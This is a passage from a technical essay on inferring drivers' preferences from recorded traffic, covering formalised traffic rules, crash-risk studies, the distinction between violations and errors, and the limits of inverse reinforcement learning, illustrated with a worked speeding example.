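where v is the speed of the following vehicle, b its strongest braking and t its reaction time, while u and c are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle in front. The first term is the distance the follower needs to brake to a stop, and the second is the distance the leader needs. The last term is how far the follower travels before braking begins. Maierhofer and colleagues set b at 10 m/s², c at 10.5 m/s² and t at 0.3 seconds.

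If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. That is a gap of less than 0.4 seconds, compared with the Highway Code's two seconds, which would be 60 metres. The distance is so short mainly because the formula assumes a reaction time better suited to a computer than a person. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance would be 32 metres.

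The required distance increases quickly when the follower is catching up. A car at 35 m/s (78 mph) approaching a lorry at 25 m/s (56 mph) needs 61.3 − 29.8 + 10.5, or 42 metres. A driver who comes within 30 metres before pulling out to overtake has therefore broken the rule, even though 15 metres is enough behind another car when both are travelling at 67 mph.

One study used formulas to check whether more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from the highD dataset, obeyed traffic rules. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed rule, 95% avoided unnecessary braking and 99% avoided illegally passing on the right. Only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Each vehicle was recorded for several seconds, and a breach at any moment counted as a failure, so a much smaller share of drivers would probably obey every rule for a whole journey.

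Even though the distance test was lenient, 37% failed it. Many of them were probably catching up with slower vehicles and about to change lanes. The formula counts an overtaking car as in its old lane until it has left completely, and makes no allowance for a driver who already has a clear lane to move into. That driver may have been reckless or may have judged the manoeuvre well, depending on what he or she had seen in the mirrors, which a drone does not record.

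The 22% who broke the speed rule are also a mixed group. The rule combines the posted limit with limits for different vehicle types, so a lorry breaks it above 80 km/h even where cars have no limit. The results do not show how many of them drove lorries. Nobody broke the rules against stopping, reversing or blocking the emergency lane, but the situations where those rules matter did not arise. Gressenbuch and Althoff, who worked on predicting violations, note that critical situations are generally rare in recorded datasets.

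Traffic law is often vague, and someone has to turn the vague parts into numbers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) gives several examples from German law. A driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle, which courts have interpreted as 10 km/h faster for lorries. The paper uses the same figure for cars for lack of another. Drivers must keep right unless the density of traffic justifies otherwise, but there is no density figure that an automated car could use. The rule that traffic already on the motorway has priority also conflicts with the rule that vehicles should merge in turn where a lane ends.

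Checking formulas against recordings can also reveal mistakes in the formulas. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their own definitions when they tried them on a public dataset. An apparent violation may therefore be a fault in the software, so it seems wise to check a sample of the flagged vehicles before treating them as offenders.

One way to handle vague rules is to leave borderline cases undecided. A project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) did this by formalising 111 German rules for motorway driving in two versions each, one to detect clear compliance and one to detect clear breaches. This looks better than a single threshold for labelling demonstrations, because a system would not learn from a borderline case as though it were a definite breach.

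Some rules refer to the driver's reasons. German law forbids driving so slowly as to impede traffic "without good reason". Maierhofer and colleagues' formula accepts only a slow vehicle ahead as a good reason, because the software can detect it. A driver who slows down because a passenger is about to be sick would therefore count as breaking the rule. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the approach to junctions, including those with traffic lights, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

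### What drivers did before they crashed

In *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016) used in-car video to study 905 SHRP 2 crashes that caused injury or property damage. They compared the seconds before each crash with samples of ordinary driving, and found error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90% of the crashes.

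Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that driving well above the speed limit, a violation, carried about 13 times the crash risk. Performance errors, such as sudden or improper braking, were also associated with crashing. Af Wåhlberg's objection to the DBQ does not apply to these findings, because analysts coded both the behaviour and the crash from recordings instead of relying on drivers' reports. The findings suggest that the DBQ's weak correlations understate how dangerous some violations are at the moment a driver commits them.

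According to VTTI's slides on the study, the figure of 13 comes from a comparison with alert, attentive and sober driving only, so speeding drivers who were also tired or on the phone would add to the apparent risk of speeding. The figure is also for driving well above the limit, so it does not show that doing 36 in a 30 zone is 13 times as dangerous as doing 30.

The study's categories also differ from the DBQ's. It distinguishes performance errors from judgement errors and counts speeding and aggressive driving as judgement errors, whereas Reason's theory classes them as violations. A reader who added up everything that Dingus and colleagues call an error would include deliberate rule-breaking in the total and wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

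Following too closely was rare or absent in the crashes, contrary to what researchers had expected. Yet a quarter of British cars travel less than two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. If the same is true of American drivers, most who follow this closely nearly always avoid a crash. They may do it because they have never had reason to think it dangerous. In that case, a recording of the habit would reflect a belief about risk as much as a preference for a short gap.

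The balance between errors and violations may also depend on how serious the crashes are. In NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026), 28% of fatal crashes in 2024 were speeding-related, compared with 13% of injury crashes and 8% of those that only damaged property. The agency relies on police reports and includes driving too fast for the conditions, so these figures partly reflect officers' judgement, but the pattern is strong. Many of the SHRP 2 crashes were minor, and a dataset of mostly minor collisions will probably understate the role of violations in fatal ones.

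### Separating violations from errors

*Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training* (De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues, 2007), a study from Delft, is the most direct attempt to separate violations from errors without asking drivers. It analysed 520 learner drivers who had completed the same 15 simulator lessons at Dutch driving schools. The software recorded 52 kinds of failure, including exceeding the speed limit by more than 5 km/h, following another car by less than one second, and drifting from the centre of the lane. The study then applied factor analysis, the technique behind the DBQ's categories, to each learner's count of each kind of failure.

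The researchers found two factors, which they interpreted as violations and errors. Speeding and close following belonged mainly to the violations factor, and poor lane-keeping in bends to the errors factor. As in the DBQ, men scored higher on violations and women on errors. Learners who drove faster committed more violations (a correlation of .71) and slightly fewer errors (−.24), which resembles the pattern that de Winter later found between questionnaire answers and recorded speed. Unlike in questionnaires, the two factors were almost unrelated (−.10).

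Practice also affected the two differently. In one task the simulator controlled the speed and the learners only had to stay in lane. Their error rate after time t was roughly

f(t) = F₀tᵇ

with b below zero. Each doubling of practice time therefore multiplied the rate by 2ᵇ, which was about 0.72 for men and 0.75 for women. In a self-paced exercise, by contrast, learners sped up with practice and committed more violations per minute. This gives researchers a possible test for recordings of new drivers. A failure that becomes rarer with practice is likely to be an error, and one that becomes more common is probably not. The test would be less useful for experienced drivers, who have stopped improving, and for mistakes that nobody points out to them.

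Some individual behaviours do not fit the factor names well. Releasing or pressing the clutch too quickly was one of the strongest signs of the "violations" factor, with a loading of .68 (a loading measures how closely a behaviour goes with a factor). Learners are unlikely to have been knowingly defying a rule about clutch speed, and may just have been in a hurry. Approaching a red light too fast went with the errors, which the researchers explain by saying that the lights were hard to see in the simulator. The "violations" factor may therefore represent haste, which often leads people to break rules, rather than a decision to break them.

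De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure intention and needed earlier questionnaire results to interpret the factors. The factors explained only 11.9% of the variation in failures. Like the DBQ, the method describes general tendencies rather than particular acts.

The Delft paper mentions two shortcuts that the traffic psychologist Talib Rothengatter had proposed for driver support systems. The first treats every departure from the norm as deliberate, which the researchers say traffic law does implicitly. The second treats a type of departure as deliberate if it normally occurs among drivers prone to violations, such as men. The second shortcut may work for comparing groups, but it judges individuals poorly. A man who misses a speed sign would count as a violator because other men often speed on purpose.

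Evidence from the drive itself is more promising. A driver who looks at the speedometer, continues at 36 and looks again a minute later probably knows the speed. The absence of a glance is much weaker evidence that the driver doesn't know it, and looking towards a sign does not prove that the driver took it in. The driver's eyes are also often hidden. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* excluded 204 of the 905 SHRP 2 crashes because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes for too long, or because the driver was not in the seat throughout.

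How often and for how long a driver speeds can also help explain the speeding. NHTSA's Motivations for Speeding project grouped drivers by how many of their trips included speeding and by how much speeding those trips contained. Speeding a lot on a few trips, rather than a little on nearly every trip, may indicate particular circumstances, such as being late. A few seconds over the limit at the bottom of a hill is more likely to be an oversight than ten minutes over it on a flat road.

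A driver who does 36 along the whole length of the same street every morning may be choosing to speed, acting out of habit, or wrongly believing that the limit is 40. Repetition mainly rules out momentary slips. To distinguish the remaining explanations, researchers would need something to change, such as a new sign that corrects the driver's belief about the limit.

Speed cameras come closest to providing such a change in ordinary traffic. A driver who slows from 36 to 30 just before a camera and returns to 36 just after it almost certainly knows both their speed and the limit. This is probably the best cue a recording can offer, provided researchers know where the cameras are and the recording covers the road before and after them. It still produces some false positives. Some drivers brake for every camera, even when they are already under the limit, and others slow down because the car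 in front has.

Slowing for a speed camera suggests only that the driver wants to avoid a fine. The driver may think the limit is absurd, or may think that everyone, including themselves, ought to obey it. Many of the motorists who told the RAC that they favoured average speed cameras may also brake for ordinary ones.

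## Why one record fits several sets of preferences

To work out what drivers want from how they drive, an analyst has to assume a decision model, which describes how drivers' preferences lead to their driving. The usual model is that drivers know the facts and mostly choose what they prefer, with some random variation. If a driver does 36 mph out of habit but would rather keep to 30, an analyst using reward inference with this model can conclude that the driver prefers 36, and the predictions for the recorded road will still be correct.

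### From a record to a set of weights

Researchers model driving as a Markov decision process, in which the driver moves through a series of states by taking actions. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. An action is what the driver does next, such as braking. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In reward inference, the analyst specifies every part of the model except the reward.

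Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed one of the standard methods to model the routes of taxi drivers. They assume that the probability of a driver taking a particular path is

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

- ζ (zeta) is a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions on a trip.
- f(ζ) is a list of the trajectory's feature totals, such as its duration and number of left turns.
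- θ (theta) is a list of weights, one for each feature. A negative weight marks something the driver avoids.
- θ · f(ζ) multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results. This sum is the trajectory's reward.
- exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of the reward.
- Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

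Two trajectories with equal rewards are therefore equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e times as likely. Drivers in this model make random mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. The formula applies when each action has only one possible result. When results are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that also includes the transition probabilities.

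The name "maximum entropy" comes from the justification for the formula. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average feature totals in the records. The one with maximum entropy adds no preference for any path beyond what those totals require.

The software fits the weights by starting with a guess, predicting the average feature totals, and comparing them with the recorded ones. If the records contain more of a feature than the model predicts, the software raises that feature's weight. It stops when the predicted and recorded totals match.

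Suppose a driver regularly uses a 3-mile road with a 30 mph limit. The trip takes six minutes at 30 mph and five at 36, so speeding saves 60 seconds. The driver does 36 on 80% of trips and 30 on the rest. If time saved is the only feature and its weight starts at zero, the model predicts an even split and an average saving of 30 seconds. The recorded average is 48 seconds, so the weight has to rise. The averages match at a weight of 0.0231 per second, which makes the 60 seconds worth 1.386 units. This is the log-odds of 80%, or ln(0.8/0.2), and corresponds to a 4 to 1 preference for 36 mph.

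If the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a car whose average totals for those features equal the driver's will score as well as the driver by the driver's own weights, whatever they are. But that may not be good enough if the driver often does things they would rather not do.

### Ambiguity with a perfect driver

Even if drivers never made mistakes, their behaviour would not identify a single reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which formally introduced the problem, showed that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. One of them assigns zero reward to everything, because no action is then better than any other. The paper suggested picking a reward under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives, but the driver's real preference may be weak.

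The maximum-entropy model excludes the all-zero reward in the speeding example, since it would predict an even split. It still leaves plenty of ambiguity once there is a second feature, the cost of breaking the limit. The 80% then shows only that

60 × (weight per second) − (cost of breaking the limit) = 1.386

A weight of 0.0231 with no cost satisfies this equation, and so does a weight of 0.0462 with a cost of 1.386. Drivers with these two sets of preferences would behave identically on the 3-mile road. But on a 1-mile road, where driving at 36 mph saves only 20 seconds, the driver who doesn't mind breaking the limit would do so on 61% of trips and the other on 39%.

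Recording the driver on both roads would distinguish between the sets of preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) cites earlier work that reduced this kind of ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider what to do when many rewards fit and no more data are available, such as records from a second road. Existing methods may pick any reward that fits, or plan for the worst one. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over a bounded set of the rewards that fit. They show that the obvious way to average, giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits, favours some behaviours before the analyst has seen any data. An average of the two rewards above would give a probability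 between 39% and 61% that the driver takes the shorter road. That is a sensible hedge, but it adds no information about this driver.

Another kind of ambiguity comes from reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that certain additions to a reward never change which behaviour is best. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

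R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R is the old reward, γ (gamma) is the discount rate and Φ (phi) is any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose Φ is K in the fast lane and zero elsewhere, and rewards lose 1% of their value each second, so γ is 0.99. Entering the fast lane then earns a bonus of 0.99K, each further second there costs 0.01K, and leaving costs K. After discounting, these amounts cancel out however long the driver stays. The driver behaves the same with or without them, so no recording can show whether they belong in the reward.

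### Four drivers with the same record

So far we have assumed that the driver knew the facts and made a choice on every trip. Without that assumption, at least four things could lead a driver to go 36 mph on 80% of trips.

**Preference.** The driver knows that speeding saves 60 seconds, thinks about it, and prefers driving at 36 by 4 to 1. Better information wouldn't change this preference, so the driver would still choose that speed 80% of the time if fully informed.

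**Misjudged time.** This driver believes that speeding saves 120 seconds, but it saves only 60. Breaking the rule counts 1.386 units against speeding, so the believed saving must be worth 2.772 units, or 0.0231 per second, to produce the recorded 80%. At that rate, the true saving is worth 1.386 units, which exactly offsets breaking the rule, so a driver who knew the true saving would choose 36 on 50% of trips.

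**Habit.** The driver arrives from a road where they always do 36, and on three trips in four they carry on at that speed without choosing to. On the other trips they make a choice, and pick 36 only 20% of the time. They therefore drive at 36 on 80% of all trips (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80), although they prefer the limit by 4 to 1 when they choose.

**Missed sign.** On three trips in four, the driver misses the 30 mph sign and does 36, thinking the limit is higher. On the other trips, they see the sign and choose 36 only 20% of the time. They therefore do 36 on 80% of all trips, the same as the habitual driver, but a clearer sign would help this driver and might do nothing for the habitual one.

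| Explanation | Recorded trips at 36 mph | Log-odds that standard inference finds | Trips at 36 mph if informed and deciding | True log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80% | +1.386 | 80% | +1.386 |
| Misjudged time | 80% | +1.386 | 50% | 0 |
| Habit | 80% | +1.386 | 20% | −1.386 |
| Missed sign | 80% | +1.386 | 20% | −1.386 |

If the driver acted out of habit or missed the sign, the analyst infers a preference that is exactly as strong as the true one but opposite to it. More trips on this road would only make the analyst more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

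Records from other roads may not help either. Suppose the driver who misjudges time always expects to save twice as much as they really do. On the 1-mile road they expect to save 40 seconds, worth 0.924 units, which is less than the 1.386 units they lose by breaking the limit, so they drive at 36 mph on only 39% of trips. An informed driver who values time twice as highly, at 0.0462 units per second, and minds breaking the limit just as much would also speed on 39% of trips. The two would speed equally often on a road of any length, because doubling the expected saving has the same effect as doubling the value of time. But if someone told both drivers the true saving on the 3-mile road, the driver who had misjudged it would fall to speeding on 50% of trips, while the informed driver would stay at 80%.

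Habit is easier to detect, at least in this simple form. If the same driver sometimes arrived from a road where they always drove at 30, habit would usually keep them at 30.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work for inferring preferences. They treat a person as a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, so it serves as the decision model. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

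They first prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. They then ask whether simplicity narrows the choice, and measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Three absurd accounts of a driver turn out to be about as short as any:

- The driver wants nothing, and has a planner that produces the recorded behaviour regardless of the reward.
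- The driver gets a reward for doing exactly what the record shows, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The driver gets a penalty for doing exactly what the record shows, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

No pair of planner and reward can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. Each of the absurd accounts adds only a line or two to the description of the behaviour. A realistic account also has to describe the driver's biases, such as how far they overestimate the time saved at each speed, so it is longer.

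Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't rule out the opposite reward. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer. The explanation that a driver likes arriving safely and plans well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the driver hates arriving safely and reliably chooses what they hate.

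Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results on the absurd pairs and the opposite reward. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which any chosen pair is short. They argue that the realistic pair is more complex but do not prove it. They point out, for example, that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple method despite centuries of trying. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, because a rule that cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite is already inadequate.

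Choosing the wrong set of preferences could lead to a large loss. An earlier theorem can be used to show that, whatever a system does, at least one reward compatible with the record would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The fairly mild assumption that drivers generally do not want to crash would rule out the driver who hates arriving safely, but it would not help us choose among the four drivers in the table, who are all believable. Asking the drivers what they want would help, but their answers are behaviour too, and treating them as sincere is a further assumption,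 though one that most people would accept.

### How much error a decision model can tolerate

No decision model will describe drivers exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct preferences. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined the three most common models. The optimality model assumes that people always take the best action. The Boltzmann model assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to

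exp(βQ)

where Q is the total reward a person can expect after taking the action and then behaving as well as possible, and β (beta) measures how consistently the person picks better actions. The maximum causal entropy model extends the approach of Ziebart and colleagues to situations involving chance.

The optimality model tolerates no error in its assumptions. The Boltzmann model can be wrong about how a person chooses and still identify the best behaviour, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action occasionally. If it must also rank all the other behaviours correctly, it can be wrong only about the value of β. The causal entropy model can similarly be wrong only about the amount of randomness.

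Of the four drivers, only the one who actually prefers 36 mph meets the Boltzmann model's looser condition. The habitual driver and the one who misses the sign mostly drive at 36, even though 30 would suit them better. The one who misjudges time also drives at 36 more often than at 30, although the two speeds are equally good by that driver's own weights.

Standard models can also disagree about a driver with no unusual bias. Ziebart and colleagues describe three routes with equal rewards, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their path model gives each route a probability of one third. A junction model, which applies randomness at each junction, gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. If a driver uses all three equally, an analyst using the junction model would infer that the separate route is worth 0.693 units (the logarithm of 2) less than the others,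 while one using the path model would find no difference.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all behaviours identically, to 1. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, no common decision model can guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same holds for any error in the transition function, which describes what follows from each action. These results contradict their 2022 view that a small error in either would presumably lead to a similar ranking of behaviours.

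The fast-lane bonus cancels out at a discount rate of 0.99, so an analyst who assumes that rate cannot tell whether the bonus is part of the reward. If the driver's real rate is 0.98, entering the lane still earns 0.99K, but the later penalties for staying there permanently add up to only 0.49K. The lane is therefore worth 0.5K to this driver. A smaller error in the discount rate would leave a smaller fraction of K, but K can be any size, so the remaining bonus could still be large.

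Skalse and Abate also show that very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model, a driver who does 36 on 50.1% of trips and one who does it on 49.9% have opposite preferences, but telling them apart would take an enormous number of trips. If both are nearly indifferent, confusing them does little harm. But they may care a great deal and choose carelessly, and we can't rule this out because we can infer only the reward multiplied by β from the record.

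These theorems concern what can be guaranteed, so they do not show that a typical inference goes badly wrong. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of the problems might disappear if the analyst considered a smaller set of possible rewards. Limiting the set to rewards based on a handful of ordinary driving features would probably exclude the peculiar fast-lane bonus. But the smaller set would have to contain the driver's true reward, and it would not help if the decision model left out habit.

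The analyst can also be wrong about which actions were available to the driver. For example, an analyst who didn't know that British lorries have speed limiters would wrongly assume that their drivers could choose to go faster. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that this kind of mistake can be catastrophic for reward inference.

### Inattention on an icy road

Drivers also fail to notice things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models this as planning with an incomplete picture of the road. The simulated driver includes only some objects, balancing the benefit of a better plan against a penalty for each object included. Biases also affect which objects the driver includes. Someone used to driving in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while a driver from southern California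 may ignore it.

The first test takes place on a grid. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving onto ice loses no points in itself, but a car on ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways into something else. A driver who notices everything avoids the ice, while one with a moderate bias against noticing it drives over some patches without expecting to slip.

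Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trips by an inattentive driver and applied a standard reward inference method to them. They fixed the rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars at their true values, and used the method to estimate the discount rate, the amount of randomness and any bonus for driving on ice. The method assumed that the driver had seen the ice, so it could explain the crossings only as a taste for ice, short-sightedness or random error.

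None of these explanations worked well. The real driver had used two patches between the cones about equally, but the fitted driver used one and largely avoided the other, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Banerjee and colleagues picked this scenario to show that reward inference can fail, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens. An analyst would at least see from the poor fit that something was wrong. In the speeding example, the analyst would have no such warning, because the wrong model fits all four drivers perfectly.

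They then tried to estimate the attention biases themselves. On the grid, they simulated 1,000 drivers and recovered the biases about ice and cones fairly accurately. They were less successful with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that nearly every driver notices them whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on behaviour.

For their most realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten scenes from the Waymo recordings where the main vehicle had to yield, merge or change lanes in traffic. They simulated 215 drivers with different biases in which vehicles they noticed, depending on how those vehicles moved. They recovered the biases reliably from 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

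The surrounding vehicles followed the paths of real traffic, but software drove the vehicle under study. The test therefore shows that the method works when drivers behave as its decision model assumes. It is still unknown whether real drivers do. Each simulated driver also kept the same understanding of the road throughout a trip, whereas a real driver might notice a hazard halfway through.

Standard reward inference assumes full attention. Banerjee and colleagues instead assume that they know the reward, and infer attention. An analyst would need to infer both for the driver who misses the 30 mph sign, which Banerjee and colleagues leave for future work. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that inferring both will require assumptions from outside the driving record.

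### Modelling the mistakes

One response to these problems is to put known human biases into the decision model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. They describe each possible person by what they value, what they believe, how they discount the future and how randomly they choose. They then use Bayes' rule:

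P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A description is more probable if it makes the observed actions likely and was plausible to begin with.

The main bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. It leads people to abandon their plans, as when a driver resolves at breakfast to keep to 30 and then goes faster once on the road.

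In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On one of the doughnut trips, they were heading for the café but gave in to temptation as they passed the doughnut shop. A standard model infers that they prefer doughnuts. The model with hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. That is slightly above even, which seems reasonable given only three meals.

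Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar journeys. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This supports the idea that people allow for bias when they judge one another, although the participants had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café.

The analyst has to know which biases to include, and will miss habit if it isn't on the list. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the decision model from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Shah and colleagues (2019) with pioneering this approach. Shah and colleagues learned the decision model and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. Separating the steps at least avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's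 setting, where both have to be inferred from the same behaviour. For drivers, though, this would probably require some trips on which the analyst already knew what the driver wanted.

A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer, if the observer models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in 20 small artificial environments and measured how well an observer could infer their rewards. Given enough data, every bias except one (a distorted response to gains and losses) revealed more about those rewards than perfect rationality did, for at least one strength of the bias. They found similar effects on a larger grid and in a driving simulation.

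Rational people with different preferences sometimes act the same way, so one driving record can fit several sets of preferences. In Chan and colleagues' example, a driver who plans far ahead behaves the same whether they prefer high or low speeds. A short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference, because they start to pass on the right if they like speed and stay in lane if they don't. Random variation in behaviour can also help reveal preferences. If a driver did 36 on every trip, an analyst would learn only that they preferred that speed, but a driver who does 36 on 80% of trips also shows how strongly they prefer it, provided the decision model is correct.

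Chan and colleagues also found that treating a biased person as rational with random errors can give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the original guess about their reward. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming random errors. This is encouraging because researchers are more likely to know that drivers have habits than to know exactly how strong those habits are.

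The speeding example gives some idea of how precise the estimate has to be. If a driver does 36 out of habit on a share h of trips, the share of deliberate choices in favour of 36 is

(0.80 − h) / (1 − h)

With the true value of 75%, this gives the correct answer of 20%. An analyst who guessed 70% would get 33% and still conclude that the driver prefers the limit. The conclusion reverses only if the guess falls below 60%.

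Habit does not make this driver's record more informative, however, because the habitual trips don't show what the driver wants. After 100 trips, the recorded share of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, but the estimate of the deliberate share has a standard error of 16 points, even if the analyst knows h exactly. Chan and colleagues' result applies to biases that make people with different preferences behave differently, whereas habit mostly makes them behave alike.

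Drivers' biases may also change with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the preferences of someone still learning to act on them. They consider learners whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, and learners who gradually come to fit the Boltzmann model. In each case they prove guarantees for some inference methods or show that such guarantees are impossible. The approach seems well suited to new drivers practising how to stay in lane, but less so to drivers who overestimate the time that speeding saves, because someone who never times the trip with and without speeding has no reason to correct the estimate.

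In the speeding example, the analyst still needs a value for h and cannot get it from the 80% figure. To find it, the analyst has to watch what the driver does when something changes, such as the road they arrive from or what they know about the limit.

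## What reward inference has recovered from recorded traffic

Researchers have fitted rewards to taxi routes, lane changes, merges and cut-ins. Before each fit, they had to choose which features the reward could contain. If the features include speed, comfort and distance to other cars but not the speed limit, the fitted reward cannot show that a driver cares about the limit, even if the driver does. How researchers tested the feature weights also matters, because a reward can reproduce recorded driving without describing what the driver wanted.

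### Fits before 2025

Work from before 2025 set the pattern for the features that later studies used. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng demonstrated several driving styles on a simulated motorway, including one that deliberately hit other cars, and looked for rewards that would reproduce each style. They knew what the driver was trying to do because they had chosen the styles themselves, an advantage nobody has with recorded traffic.

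Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 taxi study used real drivers, but it examined their choice of route, which rarely involves deciding whether to break a rule. Later researchers applied its formula to steering and speed. The formula requires a sum over every path the driver could have taken, which is impractical for a car on a motorway because there are infinitely many. Kuderer and colleagues avoided this sum in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015) by considering only the best path under the current reward weights.

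Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated how far drivers weigh other people's interests. They assumed that a driver tries to maximise

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

where φ (phi) is an angle that varies between drivers. At 0° the driver considers only their own reward, and at 45° they give both equal weight. A driver who slows down to let someone merge will tend to get a larger angle. But slowing down also avoids a collision, so if the driver's own reward gives too little weight to collisions, caution will look like generosity.

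### Personal rewards from a Californian motorway

In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Lv and Wu (2020) fitted a separate reward to each driver. They used NGSIM recordings made between 7:50 and 8:05 one morning on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101.

For each five-second clip, their software generated a set of paths the driver might have taken. These ended in the same lane or a neighbouring one, at various speeds within 7 m/s (16 mph) of the starting speed. The software then simulated each path, letting the cars behind brake if the driver got in their way, and discarded any path that led to a crash or off the road. Finally, it adjusted the weights to make the recorded path as probable as possible compared with the alternatives.

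The reward had seven features:

- the difference between the car's speed and a desired speed;
- forward acceleration or braking;
- sideways acceleration;
- jerk, meaning how abruptly the forward acceleration changed;
- risk from the car in front;
- risk from the car behind;
- the speed that other drivers lost by having to slow down.

None of these refers to a traffic rule. The two risk features come closest, because they depend on following distance. The risk from the car in front is exp(−h²), where h is the gap in seconds, so it is 0.78 at half a second, 0.37 at one second and 0.02 at two seconds. A driver who keeps the two-second gap that the Highway Code recommends has almost no risk by this measure. The formula cannot show whether that driver is following advice or feels uncomfortable any closer.

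Huang and colleagues tested the rewards on 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes. For each vehicle, they took the three paths that each reward made most probable and measured how far the closest one ended from the vehicle's real position after five seconds. The average error was 1.745 metres with personal rewards and 2.306 metres with one reward for everyone, a reduction of 24%. A pair of standard traffic models without inferred rewards had an error of 3.596 metres.

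This is reasonable evidence that drivers on the same road behave differently, but weaker evidence that each has a stable personal preference, because each car was recorded for only 50 to 70 seconds. The inferred reward for a driver who was late that morning would favour speed, and the recording could not show whether the same driver was more relaxed the next day.

In a separate test on clips left out of the fitting, the personal reward had an error of 1.816 metres. But the researchers cut each journey, about a minute of recording, into 50 five-second clips, which add up to 250 seconds. The clips must overlap heavily, so most of the driving in the left-out clips was probably also in the clips used for fitting. The general reward had an error of 2.325 metres, but it was tested on different drivers, which is harder, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

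The personal rewards were also no better than the general reward at predicting whether a driver would speed up, slow down or hold a steady speed. They were better only at predicting the exact path, so they are less useful for explaining speeding than the headline figure suggests.

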